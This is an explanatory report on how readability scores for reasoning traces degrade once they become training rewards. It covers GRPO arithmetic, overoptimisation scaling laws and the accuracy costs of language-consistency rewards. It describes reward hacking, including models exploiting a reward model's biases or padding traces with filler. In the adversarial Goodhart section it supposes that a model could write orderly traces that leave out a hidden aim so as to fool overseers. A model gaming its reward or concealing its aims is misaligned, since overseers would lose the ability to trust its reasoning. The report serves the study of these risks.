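# Goodhart effects when readability metrics become training rewards

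## What are readability metrics, and why would anyone train on them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words of attempts, corrections and checks. A readability metric scores how easily a person, or a weaker model, can follow that text. Many papers call this quality legibility. Developers use these scores to monitor what their models write, and some also add them to the training reward so that the model learns to write text that scores well.

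Chains of thought began in 2022 as a prompting trick. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), people found that a language model made fewer silly mistakes on simple logic problems if they showed it worked examples, or just told it to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to think step by step without being told to.

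Users complain about the resulting text. By October 2026 there were online translators from "Claudish", the odd dialect of Anthropic's Claude models, into English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an example in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". Safety researchers want to read the trace for signs that a model means to misbehave. Developers also train small models on the traces of large ones, and the quality of those traces affects how much the small models learn.

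### What a correctness reward leaves out

Models learn much of their reasoning ability through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and a correct answer earns a reward regardless of what the reasoning looked like.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 solutions to the same question. Each solution then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward here depends only on the final answer, but the update applies to the whole solution,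 so a right solution that switches back and forth between two languages gets the same credit as one clear enough for a textbook.

GRPO has one restraint on style, a KL penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty only discouraged drift since the last replacement.

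Sullivan and Koller put the gap in the reward formally. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the right answer. The expected reward on a question is the probability that the model π ends at y:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), summed over every possible trace z.

The trace appears only inside the sum, so traces that lead to y equally reliably count the same, whether they are in English or gibberish. From this they prove that the model's language can move arbitrarily far from human language during training without expected reward ever falling. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, this drift has a finite limit because the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

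This theorem describes what the reward permits, but it doesn't establish how often models drift in practice. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and tested it experimentally. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. Then they showed other small models parts of each trace, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning traces were harder to follow, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but with three models and one set of easy problems, that is only a reasonable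 guess.

When a language model scores readability, the measured effect of training only for correctness can be small. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), correctness-only training produced the least readable traces of the methods compared, but they scored only 2.1 points below the baseline. The paper's own method averaged 94.1 in the same table.

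### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its three remedies

The best-known case of the problem is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. The company left out human examples because it hypothesized that human habits of reasoning would limit what the model could find. It also didn't use neural reward models (trained scorers) for reasoning tasks, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

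This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the traces were hard to read, and some of them mixed English and Chinese. In the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek suggests that the mixing occurred because the underlying model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

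For R1 itself, DeepSeek applied three remedies, beginning with readable examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of prompts, and DeepSeek kept the ones with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked its output. Another DeepSeek model translated mixed-language traces into the language of the question. Fine-tuning on this material gave R1 its starting point.

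DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the fraction of words in the trace that are in the target language. If the target is English, a 1,000-word trace with 50 Chinese words earns 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward and reports that doing so slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek's last remedy was to filter the new solutions it sampled from the partly trained model for another round of fine-tuning. It found some of the output "chaotic and difficult to read", so it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

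The starting examples and the filter change what the model imitates. Only the language-consistency reward gives the model a readability score to maximise, and rewards of this kind raise the problems discussed in later sections. DeepSeek's reasons for using these methods had little to do with safety. It calls the motivation for the rewritten examples "primarily product-driven", because users like a trace that reads like a person thinking in the first person. It also concedes that this style may win trust the model has not earned.

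### How common is unreadable reasoning, and does it do anything?

The most cited survey, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), covers 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and stray foreign characters while reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models were much more readable. Within one style of training, larger models tended to be less legible, and harder questions led to less legible text. Jose had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each reasoning trace, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

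Jose also tested whether the illegible passages matter by cutting traces off where they crossed a threshold of illegibility and having the models continue from the readable part only. Accuracy fell by 53%, though it should have stayed the same if the passages were noise. Jose lists several possible explanations, including steganography (meaning hidden in innocent-looking text) and vestigial tokens (leftovers of training that no longer serve a purpose).

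The R1 result has not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code, changing only the company that hosted the model. R1's average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. Most likely, the first host was running R1 badly, and this caused much of the gibberish. Jose found this convincing and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results, adding that the grader had also inflated some scores for text that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and describes limits to what a judge can detect.

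In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had meanwhile given R1 a legibility score of 99.2% on hard problems. But they graded only traces that ended in a right answer, which inflates the score of a model whose text becomes less legible when it fails. In Jose's data, 42 of the 60 most illegible R1 responses were wrong, so a filter for right answers would have removed those 42.

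Unreadable reasoning does exist. Sullivan and Koller reproduce some of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research group METR, that includes the complete sentence "Ear illusions." Even nostalgebraist, the sceptic about R1, says the typical trace of OpenAI's o3 on the same science questions slides from odd but legible shorthand into something much stranger. But the problem seems to vary a great deal by developer, and the old R1 figures are not a good measure of how common it is.

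Nostalgebraist and Jose disagree about whether such text helps the model. On the questions where R1's traces had been worst, 78% of the original answers were wrong, against 48% with the better host. Nostalgebraist takes this as evidence that the gibberish did not help. Jose answers that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it might have written instead. Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. A developer who is thinking of rewarding readability needs to compare illegible reasoning with legible reasoning, since that bears on how much performance the reward would sacrifice. For an overseer, the relevant comparison is with no further reasoning at all, because any benefit a model draws from text that nobody can read is a problem for oversight.

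The main evidence on that second comparison is still the 53% drop, but it is weaker than it looks. Cutting a trace short removes length as well as gibberish, and we can't tell from the drop alone how much each contributed. Jose also drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy clearly rose or fell with legibility. Nostalgebraist suspects that the R1 gibberish was useless by either standard, but calls this a hunch.

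### Three families of metric

Language consistency is the easiest measure to compute, because a program only has to count the words in the target language. It detects the language mixing seen in R1-Zero but no other readability problem, so a string of random English words would get a perfect English score. The same model's score can also vary widely with the language of the test prompts. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Some of those switches are harmless, such as a closing "Final answer:" in English. Researchers also disagree about whether mixing is a fault. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) cites some work that treats it as undesirable and other work that tries to make use of it.

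Perplexity measures how poorly a chosen language model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Low perplexity means predictable text. The score catches word salad that a language count would miss, and it needs no reference answer or rubric. But predictable text isn't necessarily comprehensible. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), on the measurement of meaning in transmitted text, classes perplexity as a weak proxy for fluency that does not measure meaning. A smooth paragraph with a false step can score better than a correct line of dense algebra. The score also depends on the scoring model as much as on the text. In *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), four models of different sizes gave the same traces similar perplexities, between 1.4 and 2.0, but this is about the easiest case for agreement because all four were Llama models and a Llama model had written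 the traces.

Judge scores come closest to asking a reader. Emmons and colleagues use a scale from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the question, to 4, for text the user can follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4, because the judge rates only whether a person could follow it. To check the judge, they damaged good traces by encoding them, swapping in nonsense words or changing language every few words, and legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%. Judges can therefore detect gross damage, but they are much worse at identifying which parts of a readable trace matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two steps from one geometry solution that both raise the possibility that the model has made an error. They restarted the model many times from before and after each step. The first step made no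 difference to the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable judges picked out such steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance that noise in the measurements would allow.

A more demanding test is whether a reader can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening part of a trace and recorded how often they reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 models they tested but came 11th on this measure. The same model had scored 99.7% for legibility on the test used by Emmons and colleagues, in which a model judged the traces. The two teams used partly different problems, so the comparison is rough, but a trace can evidently be easy to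 read and still skip the steps that a weaker reader needs.

### Readable, faithful, monitorable

Readability depends on both the text and its reader. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which no one can yet observe directly. Monitorability is how well an overseer who reads the trace can detect misbehaviour. Most combinations of the three are possible. For example, Emmons and colleagues give a trace in Chinese a readability score of 0 if the question was in English, yet the trace may be entirely faithful, and an automated monitor could read it without trouble.

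Reasoning traces are dangerous when they are readable but unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) separately asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both, each time with a coherent-looking argument. At least one of those answers must have been determined by something other than the comparison in the trace, yet both traces would get full marks for readability.

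A readability score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that an overseer or user wants. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks a goal well enough while people only observe it tends to stop tracking that goal once they optimise it.

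## Why does a readability score become less reliable once it is rewarded?

The simplest way to train for both right answers and readable reasoning is to add two scores together:

R = C + λ × M

C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. M is the trace's readability score, from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 fits this form with λ = 1. The developer wants traces that a reader can follow, but the reward rises with M whether or not a reader can follow the trace.

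### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. These often occur together, and a readability reward is vulnerable to all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. Suppose a judge's score equals true readability plus a random error. The highest-scoring traces will tend to be both readable and overrated. If readability and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, traces that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, only 1 point above the mean in readability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly mild, since a higher score still means a more readable trace on average.

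That mildness depends on how rare large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares normally distributed errors with errors that follow a power law, where huge errors are rare but not negligible. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top scores. Most readability scores have a maximum, so the result doesn't apply to them literally. But a similar problem could arise with a judge that is nearly always right and very occasionally gives full marks to nonsense, because the model may find that nonsense during training and produce more of it.

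Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes text outside the range in which the score worked. Among ordinary paragraphs, for example, lower perplexity tends to go with fluency, but a phrase repeated over and over has a lower perplexity than any good paragraph. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the relationship between score and quality can change sharply outside the familiar range.

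In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. Jose's R1 results contain a likely example, since the faulty host probably caused both the gibberish and many of the wrong answers. Rewriting the gibberish as clean English would have raised the legibility score without correcting the answers. The same could happen during training. If a model writes clearly when it understands a problem, rewarding clear writing may make its writing clearer without improving its understanding.

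Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a model rewarded for readability can learn to pad its trace with explanations that the solution didn't need. More seriously, a model with an aim of its own could learn that overseers inspect confusing traces. It could then write an orderly trace that leaves the aim out, so the readability score would be high when a low score would have been useful.

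### How far can a score be pushed?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the classic measurements of this problem. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score as optimisation progressed.

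They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. It measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. For best-of-n, d depends only on n, and choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 2.4. The constant α sets how quickly true quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode.

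Under the fitted formulas, the gold score with best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases, the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, and they acknowledge that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

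True quality rises at first because the model's early answers resemble those the proxy was trained on. A higher proxy score then usually means a better answer, though noise makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests. Later answers fall outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They attribute the early shortfall to regressional Goodhart and most of the later fall in true quality to extremal Goodhart. Their argument is partly by elimination, because the simple kinds of noise they consider would slow the rise in true quality but never reverse it. They didn't test the extremal explanation directly.

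Several of Gao and colleagues' other findings matter for a developer who plans to reward a judge's score. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds for readability, a developer who uses a KL penalty to keep a model near the peak needs to know where the peak is, and finding it requires a measure of readability other than the one in the reward.

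These curves are dated in one respect, because the experiments used GPT-3 models on general instructions. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might break down for models capable of it. They also optimised the proxy alone, whereas the combined reward includes a correctness term, which is based on checking the answer and keeps rewarding right answers however much the readability score degrades. The curves are therefore a better guide to what may happen to M than to what will happen to accuracy.

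*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that penalising one known exploit may not be enough to repair a readability score.

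A 2026 result adds a limit that depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise against a proxy trained on M comparisons. (Their M is a number of comparisons, so write it as N here to avoid confusion with the readability score.) In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward can never exceed

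σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pN)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as log(pN). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. With p set to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log N. For the smallest proxy, this curve was statistically indistinguishable from a plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fitted far better than a straight line (0.571). The experiments reweighted or selected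 answers from a fixed model without training it, and they did not use human preferences. The result also applies more to trained judges than to language consistency, which is a word count and has no training data to increase.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports a divergence of this kind. When DeepSeek trained a reasoning model using a learned reward model for helpfulness, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. Judging by the chart's axes, over about 700 training steps the reward rose by at most 2 points and the share of programming problems solved per attempt fell by at most eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes this to the reasoning model learning to exploit biases in the reward model.

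DeepSeek's result is relevant to readability because a judge's score also comes from a learned or prompted model. Gao and colleagues could measure the quality behind their proxy as it rose and fell, whereas DeepSeek's chart shows a decline in Codeforces performance, which is not a measure of helpfulness. The chart is good evidence that optimising a learned score can damage reasoning, but weaker evidence that the answers became less helpful.

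### Is there a proxy that cannot be hacked?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an imperfect readability score would have to meet to be safe as a reward. A proxy, here the readability score, is hackable if switching from one policy (a way the model might behave) to another can raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward. It is unhackable if no switch between policies does this.

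This condition is extremely demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't make the condition easier to meet.

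One of their examples, about a robot that cleans three rooms, can be adapted to readability. Suppose a readable trace is in the right language, defines its symbols and skips no steps, and these three features are equally valuable. A score that checks only the language is hackable, because it ranks a trace with only the right language above a trace with both of the other features. A score that checks language and symbols is unhackable as long as a model either always or never has each feature. But language models sample their text, so a model can have a feature only some of the time. Compare a model that uses the right language half the time and has neither of the other features with a model that never skips a step but lacks the other two. The score ranks the first model higher, at 0.5 to 0, even though its true value is lower, at 0.5 to 1.

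Skalse and colleagues find that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy did. A readability score would be hackable in this sense if fully optimising it left the traces worse than they were before training. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but checking it requires some access to the true reward.

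Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. The obvious way to limit optimisation of a readability score is to give it a small weight.

### A small weight can still push hard

GRPO divides each solution's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, so even a small λ can have a large effect. The numbers below are hypothetical and assume groups of four solutions and λ = 0.2.

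| Group | Correctness | Readability | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 | 0.60 | 1.120 | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.90 | 1.180 | 1.06 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.90 | 0.180 | −1.02 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1.00 | 0.200 | −0.98 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.180 | −1.34 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0.92 | 0.184 | −0.45 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0.94 | 0.188 | 0.45 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0.96 | 0.192 | 1.34 |

In the mixed group, the advantage depends mostly on correctness. The least readable right answer has an advantage of 0.94, and the most readable wrong answer has an advantage of −0.98. Readability makes only a slight difference within the right answers and within the wrong ones, as a developer who chose a weight of 0.2 would expect.

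In the group where every answer is wrong, correctness is the same for all four solutions and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Only the readability differences remain. Each of them is multiplied by λ, but so is the standard deviation, and the two cancel:

advantage = λ(M − average M) / (λ × standard deviation of M) = (M − average M) / standard deviation of M

The advantages are therefore the same whether λ is 0.02, 0.2 or 2. They are also the same if all four answers are right, since adding 1 to every reward doesn't change them. A difference of 0.06 in readability here produces larger advantages than the difference between right and wrong does in the mixed group.

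Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this effect for a reward that adds a small bonus based on the model's confidence or on how its uncertainty varies along the trace. They limited the bonus to 0.05 either way, while agreeing with the majority answer instead of disagreeing raised the reward by 2. This kept every majority answer ahead of every other answer, but it did not keep the bonus's effect small in unanimous groups. The cancellation isn't quite exact, because their program adds a millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but in the example above λ would have to fall to about 0.00004 before that halved the advantages. Gwak and Ritter also point out that the size of an update depends on the gradients, clipping and the KL penalty as well as on the advantage.

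When only correctness is rewarded, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-known difficulty with hard problems, where every attempt fails and every advantage is zero. If a readability score is added, the model does learn from these groups, but only to write more readably. That may be harmless or even useful when all the answers are right. When they are all wrong, the update makes the most fluent wrong answer more likely. Any tendency for the model to write less clearly when it can't solve a problem would fade, so the readability score would become less useful for spotting wrong answers. Fan and colleagues avoid rewarding fluent wrong answers by giving a reward only when the language, format and answer are all right.

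How much this matters depends on how many groups are uniform, which changes during training. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as GRPO raises accuracy, most groups become almost always correct. The influence of readability can therefore grow during a run even if the developer keeps λ fixed. One precaution is to choose problems of middling difficulty. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had their model attempt each question eight times and trained only on questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. But they selected questions only once per round of training, and a question that gave mixed results at the start of a round may not do so by the end.

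*GDEPO* (2026) proves that when a reward combines correctness with other scores, a correct answer can receive a negative advantage. This can happen when nearly all the answers in a group are correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and λ = 0.2, a correct answer falls below the group's average reward when its readability is more than about 0.31 below the group's average readability. GRPO then makes that correct answer less likely because of its low readability score.

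Much of the trouble comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and some versions of GRPO leave that step out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of this number as the main difference between the three algorithms in its title. Without the division, the advantages in the mixed group above are 0.45, 0.51, −0.49 and −0.47. In the uniform group they are −0.006, −0.002, 0.002 and 0.006, and halving λ halves them, so a small weight again has a small effect. Normalising each reward separately before applying the weights also keeps λ from cancelling.

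Some experimental evidence supports dropping the division when scores are continuous. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes that the division can give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Training without it led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. However, these gains were in the training reward, which is a poor guide to true quality for the reasons above.

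*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) has better evidence, because it used outside tests. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a learned reward model, but made no difference with right-or-wrong rewards in maths. The paper's explanation is that when noisy scores are close together, much of the difference between them is noise, which the division magnifies. This fairly describes four traces that a judge has scored between 0.90 and 0.96.

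## What does a language-consistency reward cost in accuracy?

Language consistency is a convenient case for measuring how a readability reward affects accuracy, because several teams have trained the same model with and without a reward for it. Their estimates of the accuracy loss range from almost nothing to 18 percentage points. Most of that variation depends on what the model would have written without the reward. The loss is small if the model would have dropped a few foreign words into its trace, but it can be large if the model would have solved the whole problem in English.

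### Forms of the reward

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 is the share of words in the target language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of how models drift into English during reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of score with a weight of 0.5. A program removes mathematical notation, sorts the remaining words by script and calculates the share in the target script. The study also tests a threshold version, which gives a fixed bonus of 0.5 to any trace that has more than ten words and at least half of them in the target language. The minimum length prevents a model from collecting the bonus for a very short trace.

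Zhang and colleagues use an all-or-nothing language check for their M-Thinker models. A language detector examines the trace and the final answer, and both must be entirely in the language of the question. If either fails, the solution gets −1 even if the answer is right. A solution that passes gets 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a right one. A judge model determines the exact amount by comparing the trace's intermediate results with those in one of the trained model's own correct English solutions. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a much gentler reward, modelled on one from Mistral, which gives 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right language.

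*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) gives a language bonus only when the answer is right, and the bonus is worth half as much as correctness. In LANG, Fan and colleagues' method, the reward in effect multiplies scores of 0 or 1 for language, format and answer.

The table shows how much reward each form gives to four solutions to a Japanese-language question. It excludes format rewards and M-Thinker's bonus for matching an English solution.

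| Form of reward | Right, in Japanese | Right, in English | Wrong, in Japanese | Wrong, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words, weight 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of words, weight 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small bonus (0.9 and 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bonus for right answers only | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing check | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing check, a wrong answer in Japanese scores higher than a right answer in English. With a full-weight share of words, the two tie. Only the small bonus makes a right answer in English score nearly as high as one in Japanese, so training can still favor switching to English. Suppose the model is right with probability p when it reasons in English and q when it reasons in Japanese. Under the small bonus, the average reward is 0.9p for English and 0.9q + 0.1 for Japanese, so English scores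 higher once p exceeds q by more than about 0.11. With a share of words at weight 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 0.5. With the all-or-nothing check or the product, English never has the higher average reward.

### Raising the share by dilution

The share of words in the target language can rise without any improvement in the text. A 1,000-word trace with 900 words in the target language scores 0.90. If the model adds 1,000 words of filler in that language, the score rises to 0.95, because 1,900 of the 2,000 words now count. The 100 foreign words remain, and the reader has twice as much to read. In general, a trace with f foreign words out of n scores 1 − f/n, so doubling its length with filler halves the gap between the score and 1.

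This is a calculation, and none of the studies in this section documents a model adding filler to raise its score. The behavior might be rare, because filler uses computation, may run into a length limit and could distract the model from the problem, and because translating the 100 foreign words would raise the score further, to 1.00. But filler may be easier than translation for a model that switches languages because it reasons better that way, and GRPO would magnify a difference of 0.05 in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

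The other forms limit dilution in different ways. Once a trace passes the threshold of one half, more filler earns nothing, but the model can leave almost half of the text in English. The all-or-nothing check doesn't measure a share that filler could inflate, but a detector that judges a text as a whole may miss a short foreign passage, especially in a longer text. A separate weakness of sorting words by script is that a trace in Russian would pass as Ukrainian, because both languages use the Cyrillic alphabet.

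### A small cost for occasional mixing

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same starting examples as R1, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 training steps without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on AIME, a maths competition, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

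DeepSeek shows these results as curves and gives no exact values for the loss in coding. The scale of the consistency chart starts at about 0.86, which suggests that most of the model's words stayed in the target language even without the reward. The experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost by removing occasional mixing in one small model. It's good evidence that the reward prevented the decline, because DeepSeek varied the reward, but a slight difference on one coding benchmark is weak evidence about larger models or other tasks.

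DeepSeek accepted the loss in accuracy because people prefer the more readable output. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a product whose users mostly write in English or Chinese, but the tradeoff is different for users of other languages.

### A large cost when English works better

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports a much larger change. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on grade-school maths problems translated into Ukrainian. Before training, the model solved 53.8% of the test problems, and about 83% of the words in its solutions were Ukrainian. After training for correctness alone, it solved 70.9%, but only 0.3% of the words were Ukrainian. The model switched to English between about step 100 and step 250, as its accuracy rose sharply. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse.

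Collapse into English results from how the reward assigns credit. While exploring, the model sometimes answers a Ukrainian question in English. Those attempts succeed more often than the Ukrainian ones, so they get positive advantages more often, and the update makes the model more likely to answer in English.

Adding the share of Ukrainian words to the reward kept that share at 81.6%, but accuracy reached only 62.5%. The threshold version produced 85.0% Ukrainian words and 62.1% accuracy. Each version lost between 8 and 9 points of accuracy, about half of what the model would have gained from training without a language reward.

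The reward itself probably caused little of this loss, because other ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian cost about as much:

| Method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Share of words added to the reward | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Threshold bonus added to the reward | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding mostly English solutions | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less random sampling (three settings) | 63.5–65.6% | 80.6–81.9% |
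| Training on four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% |

The last three methods put no language score in the reward, but like the two rewards, they keep the model reasoning in Ukrainian. Less random sampling also narrows the model's search for solutions, which may explain some of the accuracy loss with that method. If the language reward had distorted training in some further way, it would probably have done clearly worse than the alternatives, but it did only 1 to 4 points worse.

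A test with another model, OLMo-2-7B, supports this reading. Before training on Chinese questions, it solved 35.8% of problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, when it answered Chinese questions in English, that share fell to 9.9%. The model had learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions, but had not become much better at reasoning in Chinese.

### M-Thinker's near-perfect consistency

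Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method "almost overcomes" the trade-off between consistency and accuracy. They trained two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. After two rounds of training, more than 99% of solutions were entirely in the language of the question. The larger model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 61.8%, and the smaller one's from 34.8% to 42.7%.

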